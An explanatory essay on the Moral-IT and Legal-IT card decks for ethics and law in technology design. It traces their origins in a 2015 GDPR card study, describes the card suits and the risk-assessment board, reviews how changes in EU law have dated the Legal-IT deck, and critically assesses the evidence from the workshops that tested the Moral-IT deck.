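# The Moral-IT and Legal-IT cards for ethics and law in technology design

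## Why law and ethics were put on cards, and the first deck of 2015

The Moral-IT and Legal-IT decks are two sets of printed cards for people who design information technology. Lachlan Urquhart, whose work spans technology law and computer science, and Peter Craigon made them at the University of Nottingham's Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute, in England, and released them in 2018. The Moral-IT deck has 52 cards with questions about ethics, privacy, security and law. The Legal-IT deck restates five European legal instruments on data protection and cybersecurity in a more accessible form. Horizon's web page *Moral IT and Legal IT Decks* offers both as printable files under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use.

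British public research funds paid for the project. *The Moral-IT Deck* (Urquhart and Craigon, 2021), which describes how the pair made and tested the question cards, names the project as "Moral-IT: Enabling Design of Ethical and Legal IT Systems". Horizon funded it under grant EP/M02315X/1 from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Horizon's March 2018 announcement, *Towards Moral-IT and Legal-IT by Design*, lists the same two people but gives the parent project a different title, "About Algorithms and Beyond".

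### A legal duty without design instructions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, took effect in 2018. Article 25 requires *data protection by design*, which means that organisations that collect personal data must build technical safeguards, such as encryption, and organisational safeguards into their systems. Other policies take the same approach. In an earlier version of their paper, Urquhart and Craigon (2020) cite British proposals for "secure by design" connected devices and "safety by design" on online platforms. They note that responses to a government consultation showed considerable confusion about what the safety proposal required in practice.

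Confusion is understandable, since a duty of this sort doesn't specify what to build. The 2012 draft of the GDPR required organisations to have regard to the state of the art and the cost of implementation. A design team would need to know whether "state of the art" means products on the market or prototypes in a laboratory, and what share of a budget counts as an unreasonable cost. In *Making Privacy by Design a Reality?*, Urquhart (2016) concluded that lawmakers who call for privacy by design oblige non-lawyers to take part in regulation, yet practical guidance is sparse and the legal texts are hard to understand without legal training. He wanted to reach designers "on their own terms".

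Horizon's project page, *MoralIT*, lists some difficulties that lie outside data protection law, such as connected devices becoming electronic waste when the company behind them closes. *Ethics by design* means considering such questions while designing a technology, before anyone has built it. It overlaps with *responsible research and innovation* (RRI), a research policy approach in which innovators should anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on them, engage with other people about them and act on the result. An *impact assessment* is a more procedural, structured way to find a project's likely harms and plan responses. Regulators and researchers have developed versions for privacy, surveillance, the environment and human rights.

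Designers already had several kinds of aid. A code of conduct sets out high-level principles that an organisation or profession expects its members to follow. A technical standard turns ethical aims into common requirements that many firms can apply. A checklist sets out points for a team to confirm. An ideation card carries a short prompt, often with a picture, to start or direct design ideas.

Urquhart and Craigon chose cards partly because Urquhart had used them before, and partly because people can point at them, sort them, group them and rank them, which makes the state of an argument visible. Cards also cost little, which matters to small firms without the time or staff for a full impact assessment. Citing Roy and Warren's review of 155 card decks, they acknowledge that a card can hold too much information or oversimplify it, and that it is hard to revise after printing.

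### "Playing the Legal Card"

Urquhart had earlier worked on a deck about the GDPR, made while the regulation was still a draft. Ewa Luger of Microsoft Research led the work, with Urquhart, Tom Rodden and Michael Golembewski of the University of Nottingham. Their paper *Playing the Legal Card*, for the CHI conference on human–computer interaction in Seoul in April 2015, describes a survey of lawyers, the making of the deck and a set of workshops with designers.

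In the survey, seven legal academics in Britain answered open questions about four parts of the draft: notification of data breaches, consent, the right to be forgotten, and privacy by design. Their answers shaped the wording of the cards. The draft pointed towards a 24-hour deadline for breach notifications, but the academics cared more about accuracy than speed and feared that frequent or incomplete warnings would wear users out. Many doubted the legal idea of consent itself, which they found too fixed when people change their minds and data keep moving. They disagreed about the right to be forgotten, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in certain conditions. One worried that crude technical solutions would overreach and harm political debate, while another thought people should be able to remove their data from any system once they withdrew consent.

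All seven thought privacy by design important, but they questioned whether the designer, the manufacturer or someone else would bear the duty. One warned that a search for purely technical solutions could displace other measures and "turn substantial debates about ethics and law into mere software design issues". This objection applies to the basic idea of the cards, because turning a legal right into a prompt for a design session could have that effect. Luger and colleagues reported the warning but did not design the workshops to test it.

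The 2015 deck had 35 cards in four suits. Five regulation cards covered the four legal areas. Ten system cards each described a product, the data it would collect and the kind of organisation that wanted it. Ten user cards named groups of people, and ten constraint cards set limits such as low cost or poor connectivity. The system and constraint cards came from conversations with developers about products already under development or discussion. One system card, "Tracking Truancy", described a government department commissioning a location-based system that would let parents and teachers follow pupils who skip school. The card presented truancy as a problem of deprived urban areas and a cost to the state, and left designers to raise the pupils' side.

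Twenty-one designers tried the deck in four groups. They ranged from interface specialists to systems architects, who plan the technical structure of a system, and had between one and sixteen years of experience. Five had a working knowledge of data protection law, including one privacy specialist. Most of the others had received some basic training at school, university or work.

Each group drew its cards blind and laid them face down. A strict 30 minutes began when the group turned over its system card. The user card followed after five minutes, the constraints after ten and the two regulation cards after fifteen, which left the second half of the session for reworking the design in the light of the law. Afterwards the group sorted its cards by importance, once for the concept and once for the technical design. No group drew the truancy tracker; the draws were these:

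| Group | System | Users | Constraints | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always-on wearable health device | Everyone | High level of user control | Right to be forgotten; explicit consent |
| 2 | Wearable cameras for shopping | People aged 65 and over | Limited connectivity; low cost | Data processing; data collection |
| 3 | Car that takes over when it senses bad driving | Ex-offenders and people on probation | Low energy; maximum data | Explicit consent; breach notification |
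| 4 | Health device tied to medical records and a store card | Women of all cultures and faiths | Low cost; minimal distraction | Privacy and processing; breach notification |

The researchers held the legal cards back so that they could separate worries the designers already had from worries the cards provoked. Groups 1, 2 and 4 began to discuss the protection of users' data as soon as they saw the system card, so the legal cards cannot have prompted their concern. The researchers may have put the subject in their minds, though, by asking everyone beforehand what they knew about data protection. The legal cards gave these groups more detail. One member of group 4 had not expected the duty to report breaches and found the thought of designing for it "quite scary".

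The best evidence that the cards changed a discussion comes from Group 3, whose members were mostly systems architects. At first they saw data protection as a danger to themselves. They chose to keep the car's data in the car so that, if the police asked where an ex-offender was, the company could plausibly deny knowing. They did not consider the user's consent until they turned over the consent card. They then proposed projecting the information onto the windscreen and treating starting the engine as agreement. The group laughed when one member remarked that they had just reinvented terms and conditions.

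Other groups were more inventive. Group 1, which had to design for everyone, proposed a charm bracelet with a bead for each type of health data. Users would clip a bead on to consent to sharing that type of data and unclip it to withdraw consent. Group 2 proposed cameras that would start collecting data when the wearer entered a shop and stop when the wearer got home. Groups 2 and 3 meant well but knew little about their users. Group 2 assumed that people over 65 were frail, forgetful and incapable of reasoned decisions, and group 3 assumed that ex-offenders would offend again.

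The main finding is that designers wanted to protect users but rarely connected this with regulation, which they saw as a compliance matter outside their work, for lawyers or specialists to deal with later. A systems architect in group 4 said that "you always think of regulation as an afterthought". Interface specialists were more willing to see the law as part of their job, while systems architects and programmers tended to see it as a limit on what a system could do. Some participants suggested creating the role of "regulation designer", whom a team could call in as needed. Group 3 preferred to consult an outside lawyer.

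Designers in every group tried to reduce risk by choosing where to store data, usually on the user's own device. Some did this to give users control, while group 3 did it mainly to avoid liability. The measure is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should collect the data at all, so the results give some support to the legal academic's warning.

The evidence for the deck itself is more modest. All the groups ranked the regulation cards below the system and user cards and above only the constraint cards, even though the designers had just spent fifteen minutes on the law. All 21 participants said they had learned of new aspects of data protection, but they said this to the makers of the cards at the end of a session, and the study had no comparison group or follow-up. It supports using the cards to raise awareness in teaching or early design meetings, which is where the participants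 thought they belonged. For actual design work they wanted more detail, and groups 3 and 4 both had to ask the facilitator what the breach rules required.

### From the privacy deck of 2016 to the decks of 2018

By early 2016 the European institutions had agreed the text of the GDPR, and Urquhart wrote a new deck covering the whole regulation rather than the four topics of the 2015 cards. He described it that February in *New Information Privacy (by Design) Cards*, a post for Horizon's doctoral training centre. The deck had five legal suits. Four held "action" cards on designers' responsibilities, users' rights, the principles of data protection (including consent) and international matters such as transfers of data to the United States. The fifth held background cards that defined terms such as "personal data" and "data controller". Urquhart kept the system, user and constraint cards from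 the first deck. He found it hard to cut long legal paragraphs down to card size without using jargon or losing the intent of each provision.

He and his colleagues took this deck to universities, multinational companies, small firms and public bodies, according to Horizon's *Privacy by Design Cards*. A partner project at New York University, which had $175,000 from the US National Science Foundation, ended in autumn 2016, according to the University of Nottingham's *information privacy by design cards*. In a later Horizon interview, *Regulatory challenges of emerging data drive technologies*, Urquhart recalled that participants in a focus group on the workshops began asking about their own legal situations. Large companies often had in-house advisers, but small ones did not and saw the cards as a way to find out which questions to ask. This is good evidence that small firms wanted help,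 though it does not show whether the cards improved anyone's compliance.

In the same interview, Urquhart said he hoped to extend the approach to information security, intellectual property and digital ethics. The 2018 decks did so, dividing the work between them. The Legal-IT deck restates the law and covers five legal instruments, where the 2016 cards covered one. For the Moral-IT deck, Urquhart and Craigon wrote open questions about "your technology", because they reasoned that a team cannot easily dismiss a direct question and has to come up with an explanation. They left out the suits of invented systems, users and constraints, and replaced the 30-minute game with a board that leads a group through a short impact assessment.

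The law had also changed. Designers in 2015 had worried about a 24-hour deadline for reporting breaches, a rule that was reflected in the first deck but never took effect. The matching question in the Moral-IT deck, as Horizon published it, gives 72 hours.

People in the earlier sessions had often taken the cards for a game, so Urquhart and Craigon designed the Moral-IT deck like ordinary playing cards. This format also limited them to 52 cards and required them to sort every question into one of four suits.

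## What is in the two decks and how the board works

Each of the Moral-IT deck's four suits has 13 cards, running from two to ace. Urquhart and Craigon add two blank cards to each suit and 12 narrative cards, which brings the full set to 72. Each of the 52 main cards has a title, a picture and a question, and each suit has its own colour on the back. (Anyone who plays a real card game with them will give away some of their hand.) The suits look like this, with some of the questions in paraphrase:

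| Suit | Marks | Sample questions | Ace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Diamonds, padlock | *Trustworthiness*: how does your technology create secure relationships that users can trust? *Secrecy*: does it keep secrets, from whom and why, and should it? *Secure for Whom*: does everyone it affects get equal security? | What is the most embarrassing thing about your technology, and would you change it? |
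| Ethics | Spades, globe | *Trust*: how do you gain and keep citizens' trust? *Meaningful Transparency*: do you know why your technology acts as it does, and can you explain it to people? *Power Asymmetry*: where does power lie, and is it balanced? | In what setting will people use this technology, and why does that matter? |
| Privacy | Hearts, eye | *Limited Data Collection*: do you collect only what a specific purpose needs, and keep it for a limited time? *Location Privacy*: do you collect users' location, and do you need to? | When did a new technology last amaze you, and why? |
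| Law | Clubs, scales | *Precautionary Principle*: given the future risks, should you go ahead at all? *Liability*: what harm can you foresee, and who is responsible for it? *Criminality*: how do you handle undesirable or criminal uses? | How can your technology embody human virtues? |

Urquhart and Craigon modelled the aces on *Oblique Strategies*, Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt's 1975 deck of cryptic prompts for people stuck in creative work. The aces are only loosely related to their suits. Amazement at a new gadget, for example, has little to do with privacy.

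The other cards don't sort neatly either. Environmental Protection is in the law suit and Sustainability and E-Waste in the ethics suit, while two cards in different suits deal with telling users about a data breach. The precautionary principle is a legal doctrine about acting to prevent harm before the science is certain, and Urquhart and Craigon point out that environmental law applies it quite strictly. The card presents it as a moral question: "Just because you can, should you?" Trust and Trustworthiness are similar cards, but they can need different answers. A company could answer the Trust card with a good advertising campaign, but the Trustworthiness card needs an answer about the system and its security.

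The questions refer to "your technology" so that a team has to explain itself. In the 2020 version of their paper, Urquhart and Craigon say they also wanted to avoid a checklist that would certify a design as ethical once completed. They describe the deck as "evaluation" cards, for reflecting on design choices rather than generating ideas. Open questions also let a group use the same card in different roles. Trustworthiness might be the risk and Meaningful Transparency the response, or a group might start with transparency as the risk. Urquhart and Craigon chose "technology" over "computing" or "systems" to make the deck useful to more people.

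Some of the questions are less open than this suggests. The Integrity card, for instance, consists of two questions, whether the technology is honest and whether people can rely on it, and a hurried team can answer yes to both without discussing them.

The narrative cards are for people working alone, for invented scenarios and for short sessions such as classes. There are six, with two copies of each. The user describes a technology, names three groups of people it affects directly or indirectly, and thinks through two contexts of use. With the remaining cards, the user identifies any new technical approach that might be riskier than current ones, the three biggest risks, and two safeguards with two practical constraints on them. Urquhart and Craigon did not analyse how well these cards work. Unlike the board, the cards require users to list the people their technology affects.

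### The Legal-IT deck and the law it restates

According to Horizon, the Legal-IT deck covers the relevant rights, principles, definitions and responsibilities in five legal instruments: the GDPR, the draft e-Privacy Regulation of 2017, the Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive of 2016, the Cybercrime Convention of 2001 and the Attacks Against Information Systems Directive of 2013. By the end of 2026, the cards on two of the five were out of date because the law had changed.

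The draft e-Privacy Regulation, which would have set new rules for the confidentiality of electronic communications and for online tracking, never became law. According to Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, the European Commission presented the draft in January 2017 and meant it to take effect together with the GDPR. The member states took until February 2021 to agree on a common position, and their negotiations with the European Parliament then failed. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it was dropping the proposal. It approved the programme's withdrawals that July and published the list in October, as the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) records. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, now lists the proposal under *Procedure 2017/0003/COD* as "Proposal withdrawn". Cookies and similar tracking still fall under the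 e-Privacy Directive of 2002, which the regulation would have replaced. A designer who relies on these cards may therefore be following a rule that never applied, or one that applies under a different law.

The NIS Directive became law and required operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 repealed it from 18 October 2024 and covers many more organisations. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists NIS2 among the EU's main cybersecurity laws, alongside newer ones such as the Cyber Resilience Act. The 2018 deck has no cards on that act, which sets security requirements for digital products and so probably matters more to a designer of connected devices than the NIS Directive did.

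The GDPR remains in force, and the cards on it should still be largely sound, but changes are under negotiation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Their text would keep the current definition of personal data and clarify the meaning of pseudonymisation, a technique that makes data harder to link to a person, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It would also change how organisations report data breaches and security incidents, and let developers use personal data to build and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that many AI companies already rely on this ground, though its legality has been in dispute. None of this is law yet, and the Parliament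 expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

The last two instruments concern crime, and the cards on them are probably still usable. The Cybercrime Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The 2013 directive requires EU countries to punish offences such as illegal access to information systems. Anyone who prints the Legal-IT deck today should remove the e-Privacy cards and replace those on the NIS Directive.

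### The board, step by step

The board is a large sheet on which a group lays cards and sticks notes. In the workshops that tested the deck, Urquhart and Craigon gave the groups this sequence:

1. Describe the technology, real or hypothetical, on a note at the top left.
2. Write one main ethical risk on a note at the top right.
3. Choose the five cards most closely associated with that risk.
4. Lay them in a row, from the least important on the left to the most important on the right.
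5. Explain the choices on notes below the cards.
6. Under each risk, place cards that name principles for reducing it, or write a note if no card fits.
7. Explain these safeguards on another row of notes.
8. On the last row, note what might get in the way of the safeguards, such as legal, organisational, social or technical barriers.

The group talks throughout and ends with an open discussion. Five cards is a guide, and some groups laid out clusters instead. Urquhart and Craigon showed each group a worked example first and stayed to help. They acknowledge that groups without a facilitator would need a written rulebook.

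According to Horizon, this procedure draws on sources including formal assessments of ethical, social, surveillance and privacy impacts, and research on designing with human values in mind. Critics of responsible innovation have warned of tick-box exercises that amount to a "new bureaucracy of virtue". Urquhart and Craigon hoped that limiting a group to one risk at a time would stop people feeling overwhelmed. The group can clear the board and start again with another risk, and keep the finished sheet as a record to revise as the project goes on.

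One drawback of this order is that the group names its main risk before it chooses any cards. The cards can then add detail to a worry the group already has, but they are less likely to lead it to a more important one. A group that has overlooked its most serious problem may fill in the whole board without finding it. Repeating the exercise helps only if the group thinks of the missing risk the second time, or takes its next risk from the cards. The steps also cover only harms, though Urquhart and Craigon say that later versions of the board include benefits.

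The sources are also inconsistent about whether using the board involves assessing likelihood. The 2021 paper names four stages: identifying risks, assessing their importance and likelihood, finding safeguards, and exploring the difficulties of putting them into practice. Horizon's 2018 announcement and the notice for a 2020 talk on Urquhart and Craigon's deck also mention likelihood. But in the steps that participants followed, they rank their cards by importance and never estimate how probable a harm is. The 2020 version of the paper has the same steps and leaves likelihood out of its list of four stages. UXP2's *Moral and Legal Decks*, a catalogue of ethics methods for designers, takes its instructions from the decks' own website and also omits likelihood.

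The board's makers included likelihood in their plan and in their description of the board, but not in the written procedure they tested. A group may still consider it when ranking. If it doesn't, a remote catastrophe and a minor harm that is almost certain to happen can end up side by side, with nothing on the sheet to show a difference that most risk assessments treat as basic.

### A worked example: car insurance priced by behaviour

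One workshop group consisted of four people from the finance, software and human resources industries. They chose to discuss insurance that costs more or less depending on how the customer behaves, and concentrated on car insurance, where the insurer would track people's driving. As their main risk they gave discrimination and limits on autonomy. Urquhart and Craigon list the five risk cards in this order:

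1. *Overt Bias and Prejudice*: does the technology openly treat one group of people differently, and why?
2. *Autonomy and Agency*: what does it do to users' freedom of choice, and does it limit that freedom unreasonably?
3. *User Empowerment and Negotiability*: how can people keep choosing whether to use the system?
4. *Privacy in Public*: does it use information from public spaces, and how does it protect the rights of the people there?
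5. *Location Privacy*: does it collect users' location, and does it need to?

First place seems to mean most important, because in the transcript one member persuades the others to put bias above autonomy. Under Privacy in Public, the group worried that someone might use the tracking data for purposes unrelated to insurance.

The top card is an awkward fit because an insurer that prices by behaviour treats people differently on purpose. The group needed to ask which differences are unfair, and the word "overtly" doesn't help with that, because a pricing rule can look neutral and still cost some people more. For example, charging extra for driving at night would raise prices for customers who drive to night shifts.

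The group chose Meaningful Transparency, Duty of Care, Consumer Protection, Taking Responsibilities and Limited Data Collection as safeguards. Under the instructions, each safeguard should go below a particular risk, but the published table lists the safeguards without linking them to risks, so matching them to the five risks would be a guess.

Two of the safeguards translate fairly easily into requirements. Meaningful Transparency would mean that the insurer could explain a premium to the driver who pays it. Limited Data Collection would mean gathering only the driving data that the price depends on and deleting it after a set time. The others are harder to turn into something an engineer could build. Taking Responsibilities, for example, is a question about whether the team has systematically assessed the effects on privacy, so choosing it commits the team to a further assessment. Although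 discrimination was part of the main risk, none of the five would clearly require the insurer to check whether its prices disadvantage particular groups. Consumer Protection comes closest, with a question about unfair commercial behaviour that causes harm or discrimination. The group did not use the Fairness and Justice card.

The group placed the Precautionary Principle card and the Resilience and Low Redundancy card in the row for obstacles. The latter is about whether a system can withstand unforeseen weaknesses and keep working under strain. One note attached to the safeguards reads "Make what is perfect more human". The table does not explain the note or the choice of obstacles.

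The Precautionary Principle card is about whether to build the technology at all, but the group placed it among the practical difficulties of introducing safeguards. That is a strange place for it, though the group may have had a good reason. The board has no step for deciding whether to go ahead, so doubts about the whole project have no obvious place on it. A group that follows the instructions will normally finish with a plan for building its product more carefully.

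### Objections to value lists and printed cards

Any deck like this depends on someone's choice of values. Urquhart and Craigon discuss a criticism of value sensitive design, an approach developed by Batya Friedman and others that asks designers to consider human values throughout their work. Its founders listed values "with ethical import", and Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche in 2009, and Borning and Muller in 2012, questioned how they had chosen them. One complaint was that such lists favour Western liberal values, such as privacy, justice and autonomy. The criticism came partly from within, since Alan Borning had helped write one of the main accounts of the approach.

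Urquhart and Craigon accept the criticism and say that their own cards reflect their training in computing, technology law, human–computer interaction, social studies of science and critical theory. They reply that the values on the cards are a way to start a conversation, which can include whether these are the right values. Groups can reject, rewrite or replace a question, and they can write new ones on the blank cards.

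This is a reasonable defence of individual cards but a weaker one of the deck as a whole. A quarter of the cards concern privacy and another quarter security, and a group that rejects one question still has the rest of the suit to consider. There is no card on community or religious duty. Urquhart and Craigon report that workshop participants asked for a card on consent and one on data misuse, both of which fit the values already in the deck. This is to be expected when technologists fill in the blank cards. If the worry is that designers overlook what matters to people unlike themselves, a blank card will help only when some of those people take part.

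The other objection, from Roy and Warren, is that cards can oversimplify and are hard to change after printing. Urquhart and Craigon observe that groups combined cards into clusters, which let them describe a complicated risk without reducing it to a single principle. This helps when the cards are accurate but incomplete, but it doesn't correct a misleading one. On the Lawful Processing card in the printable edition from the Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute, the question of whether a technology handles personal data lawfully leads straight to how "you" obtain consent. Consent is only one of the legal grounds in the GDPR, and legitimate interest is another. A reader can add this on a blank card, but only if they already know it.

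Urquhart and Craigon suggest updating the decks with blank cards, stickers, a pen or an extra "booster" deck. They also chose pictures that a computer can recognise, so that Cardographer, a related project that tracks the use of physical cards, could attach digital information to the cards. These measures are probably enough for the Moral-IT deck, because a question such as "who is responsible for these?" goes out of date slowly. The 72-hour deadline on the breach card is an exception, but users could correct it with a pen if the law changed.

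The Legal-IT deck needs more than blank cards, which let users add a new law but don't show them that an old one is gone. The deck is meant for people who don't follow legislation. A corrected file would fix this, and it would be cheap because users print the cards themselves. Horizon's download page still offers the deck with the draft e-Privacy Regulation and the 2016 directive among its five sources. A newer Nottingham website, Cards for Responsibility (2025), offers the Moral-IT deck but not the Legal-IT deck.

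## The five workshops that tested the Moral-IT deck

Urquhart and Craigon tested the question cards and the board in five workshops, which lasted two and a half hours on average. Twenty people took part. Sixteen were academics from four teams, each of which discussed a technology it was already developing. The other four made up the industry group that discussed car insurance. They had not met before, though two had the same employer, and they chose their product when the session began.

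| Group | People | What they were designing | Main risk they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory device (Internet of Things) | 6 | An object with online storage that captures personal memories and blends them with outside media | Exposure of sensitive data; changes in users' capacity to consent |
| Bus app (smart transportation) | 2 | An app to help, inform and entertain passengers between campuses | What the app collects and makes public from users' own content |
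| Gifts (mixed reality) | 4 | A platform for attaching digital content to a physical object | Inappropriate sharing, such as bullying or illegal content |
| Game tracking (affective computing) | 4 | A camera system that tracks how people interact with games and turns the data into souvenirs | Whether people understand how it works and what it stores |
| Insurance (software development) | 4 | Insurance with a price that depends on the customer's behaviour | Discrimination and limits on autonomy |

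Affective computing is work on systems that detect or respond to emotion. The memory group has two main risks because it filled in two boards. It met first, and Urquhart and Craigon asked it for ten risk cards instead of the five they settled on later.

The two authors facilitated the sessions, recorded them and kept the boards. They then did a thematic analysis, labelling recurring ideas in the transcripts and debating the labels until they had a set of themes.

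### How the groups chose their cards

Many participants struggled at first to discard anything, because almost every card seemed to apply to their technology. Groups commonly dealt out the pack, and each member sorted a share into relevant and irrelevant cards, then read the relevant ones aloud for the others to accept or reject. Urquhart and Craigon call this *ethical sorting* and think it helped people who found the range of principles intimidating, because they could consider one card at a time.

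Some groups put related cards together, which the authors call *ethical clustering*. The two people designing the bus app laid out nine cards in four clusters. One cluster contained Identities Management, Obfuscation (protecting people's identities, for instance by making them anonymous) and Attribution and Responsibility. Another contained Duty of Care, Liability and Criminality. They used the Attribution and Responsibility card to link clusters, because somebody has to be responsible for protecting identities.

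The bus app's clusters help describe a complicated risk, but the gift group's clustering seems more like a way to group overlapping cards. One member picked out five cards, on obfuscation, identities, secrecy, data breaches and confidentiality, and twice said that a card was "kind of the same thing" as another. Only Obfuscation reached the group's final row. Some clusters may simply reflect that the deck has several cards on one subject.

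Groups also compared cards two at a time, either to replace one with the other or to decide which should rank higher. The paper compares the ranking to a bubble sort, a computing procedure that orders a list by comparing pairs of items and swapping those in the wrong order. In the insurance group, one member proposed Data Security, which asks about unanticipated disclosures, because the insurer would hold records of people's movements. The group preferred another member's card, Location Privacy, because it was more specific.

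The group may have lost something in that swap. One member had just imagined relatives on a shared policy asking what somebody was doing in a particular area. The Data Security card covers that worry about disclosure, while the Location Privacy card is about whether to collect locations at all.

### One card, three readings

Urquhart and Craigon use the word *anchor* for a reference point that keeps a discussion on its subject. Their main example is the Privacy in Public card. The memory group used it to discuss consent, because photographs, video and sound can capture families and passers-by. The insurance group worried about other uses of driving data. The gift group imagined somebody opening a present in public and everyone hearing a private recording, such as a person singing.

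The question on the card concerns information from public places, but the gift group discussed private material that escapes into them. The group still found a real problem with its product. It seems that the card prompted the discussion and the group's knowledge of its own technology led it to the problem. This supports the use of open questions, though it also means the exact wording may matter less than the makers suppose.

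The authors contrast the cards with "inappropriate anchors", their term for the anecdotes and slogans that participants brought with them. People described a responsible company as a bit "Ben and Jerry" and quoted Google's "don't be evil" with some sarcasm. The game-tracking group wondered how Amazon had persuaded customers that its Alexa speaker doesn't record them. One member suggested telling users outright that the system stored nothing, and added "Scout's honour".

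A promise of that kind is a poor safeguard. But the Amazon comparison was relevant to a team that needed people to trust a camera, and the team might have learned something from how Amazon explains its speaker. Participants also used these examples while they had the cards in front of them, so the cards added better reference points but didn't replace the weaker ones.

### Equal participation and the IMAGINE RRI cards

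According to Urquhart and Craigon, the cards "levelled the playing field" and let people contribute regardless of their expertise or seniority. Nobody holds the whole pack, so group members have to listen to one another to learn what is on the other cards. A card also gives some authority to a point that a person might hesitate to make alone.

The authors' evidence is mainly the insurance group's exchange about whether to rank bias above autonomy. They don't give the members' ranks, so it is unknown whether the member who won that argument was junior to anyone there. The memory group would have been a better test, since it included postdoctoral researchers and full professors, but the authors quote no disagreement between a junior and a senior member and give no figures on who spoke.

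Urquhart and Craigon compare their result with one that Felt, Fochler and Sigl reported in 2018. These researchers at the University of Vienna made IMAGINE RRI, a set of cards for discussing responsible research with life scientists. They had run 11 sessions when they submitted their paper, mostly with people at different career stages, and found that the format "strongly moderated" the unavoidable hierarchies. In one session, a group leader defended temporary contracts by arguing that deadlines make people do their best now. Another participant replied that a strict deadline is unhealthy when research runs into delays nobody could have planned for.

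The two methods differ in ways that could affect equality among participants. In Vienna, every participant gets the same cards, picks a couple and explains the choice, and the group doesn't have to agree. A group using the Moral-IT board has to agree on a few cards and rank them, so a professor's preference could prevail. Some of the Vienna cards also state sceptical views of researchers' responsibility, so a doubter can choose a card that fits their view. Most of the Moral-IT questions presuppose that the team should have an answer.

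Felt and her colleagues said their extracts were illustrations, not a systematic test of effectiveness. Two teams of card-makers have formed the same impression from their own sessions, which makes the effect plausible, but neither team measured it.

### Mixed moral reasoning and where it starts

Philosophers often distinguish theories that judge an action by its consequences from theories about good character or duty. Workshop participants moved quickly among all of these, talking about their own intentions, the laws they had to follow and what other people might do with their product. The researchers could not identify a dominant theory, and they call this mixture "intertwined ethics".

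The memory group, for example, used the Temporality card to discuss what would happen to a user's recordings after death. Members asked who would manage the user's identity and how to ensure that others remembered the user as he or she had wanted. In the insurance group, a developer pointed out that somebody else could put a machine learning system to objectionable uses even if the developer had written it with entirely ethical intentions.

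The workshops are only weak evidence that technologists habitually reason like this, though it is plausible that they do. The deck is also a mixture, with an ace about human virtues, a Rule of Law card and a Risk Minimisation card, so people who work through it will probably have a mixed discussion whatever their usual way of thinking.

The authors also found that a group's view of itself shaped the rest of its workshop. The game-tracking group thought its field was careless. "Computer vision people are not worried about people being creeped out," one member said, and the team wanted to be different by building in privacy and user control from the start. Because the group had decided its intentions were good, it saw other people's misconceptions as the main danger.

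Urquhart and Craigon warn that developers who think of themselves as good may not notice the harm their work could do, and they recommend making such assumptions explicit at the start of a session. This advice is useful to facilitators because the board has no step for it.

### Explaining a camera with water

The game-tracking group spent much of its discussion on how to show people what its camera collected and how they could store, share or delete the data. The system recorded only certain points of interest rather than taking and keeping a picture, and the group wanted to "decamera the camera" so that people would see the difference.

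One idea was to represent data as a liquid. A container could fill as the system gathered data and empty as the user deleted it, and sharing could look like one person's liquid diluting in everyone else's. One member recalled a USB stick, perhaps only a design, that swelled as it filled with files. Another member objected that this was "a visual trick", since nothing inside the device swells.

The group then doubted the whole approach. Combining one person's records with other people's does not dilute them, but somebody who watches a drop disappear into a tank may conclude that nobody could ever pick those records out again, which isn't always true. An image that makes a system easy to understand can therefore give people a false idea of their privacy. The members asked whether they needed a metaphor or a view of the actual process, and they called some of their own ideas "parlour tricks".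 They wrote "visualisation" on the board as an obstacle and did not reach a conclusion.

This is the authors' most detailed example of the cards affecting thought about a design, and the discussion was a good one. They also claim that without the cards and the board such issues "would likely remain unconsidered". That is hard to accept for this group, because its members arrived with worries about how the public would see their system and might well have argued about metaphors anyway.

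### Law first, and less scrupulous competitors

The insurance group started from the law. One member described the usual hierarchy at work as running from law to company policy to individual cases. Many designers in the 2015 workshops had left the law to specialists, but these four used it to work out what a company may do before they considered what it should do.

Unlike the academics, they also worried that competitors who skip ethical safeguards could undercut companies that pay for them. One member said "there will always be somebody who is willing to do it", with access to the same markets and perhaps fewer scruples.

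The same speaker began by saying that being able to do something doesn't mean you should, which is almost the question on the Precautionary Principle card. The group probably put that card in the row for obstacles because it is hard to hold back when a rival won't.

Urquhart and Craigon conclude that ethics tools should fit a company's business practices and ideally improve them. That may help when an ethical product also sells better. Otherwise, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every insurer, which one firm can't create through internal discussion. The contrast between industry and universities also needs caution, because it is based on four people talking about a product they had chosen that day.

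### Few cards for safeguards

An appendix, which is easiest to read in Urquhart and Craigon's 2020 version, lists the cards on each of the six boards:

| Board | Risk cards | Safeguard cards |
|---|---|---|
| Memory device, first board | 10 | 6 |
| Memory device, second board | 10 | 0 (written notes instead) |
| Bus app | 9 | None listed |
| Gifts | 5 | 2 |
| Game tracking | 15 | 1 |
| Insurance | 5 | 5 |

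That makes 54 cards for risks and 14 for safeguards, and 11 of the 14 were on two boards. Groups could also write notes, so a group with few safeguard cards may still have had plenty of safeguards. The blank entry for the bus app could mean that the pair wrote notes, ran out of time or had no ideas.

Even so, most groups found the cards much more useful for describing a problem than for solving it. The game-tracking group's only safeguard card was Meaningful Transparency, but the group could not work out how to provide transparency. The authors concede that such a card can start a discussion without supplying a solution. They do not assess the safeguards that groups wrote on notes, so it is unclear whether the boards contained workable plans.

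### A design probe or a design tool

Urquhart and Craigon describe the deck as a *design probe*, an object that encourages people to engage with a question and answer it in their own setting. The workshops succeeded by that standard, since the transcripts show people reading the cards, disagreeing about them and connecting them to specific features of a product. One participant with long experience in software said teams usually consider ethics retrospectively, and liked the idea of using the cards before a team had started on a system.

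The authors also make the larger claims that the process gives a team a plan that will support it in building a more ethical system, and that card-based methods can "democratise" ethical deliberation. The study could not test either claim. It had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the cards from that of spending two and a half hours on ethics with two knowledgeable facilitators. A checklist or a plain conversation might have done as well. The authors also did not follow the designs afterwards to see whether any safeguard reached a finished product.

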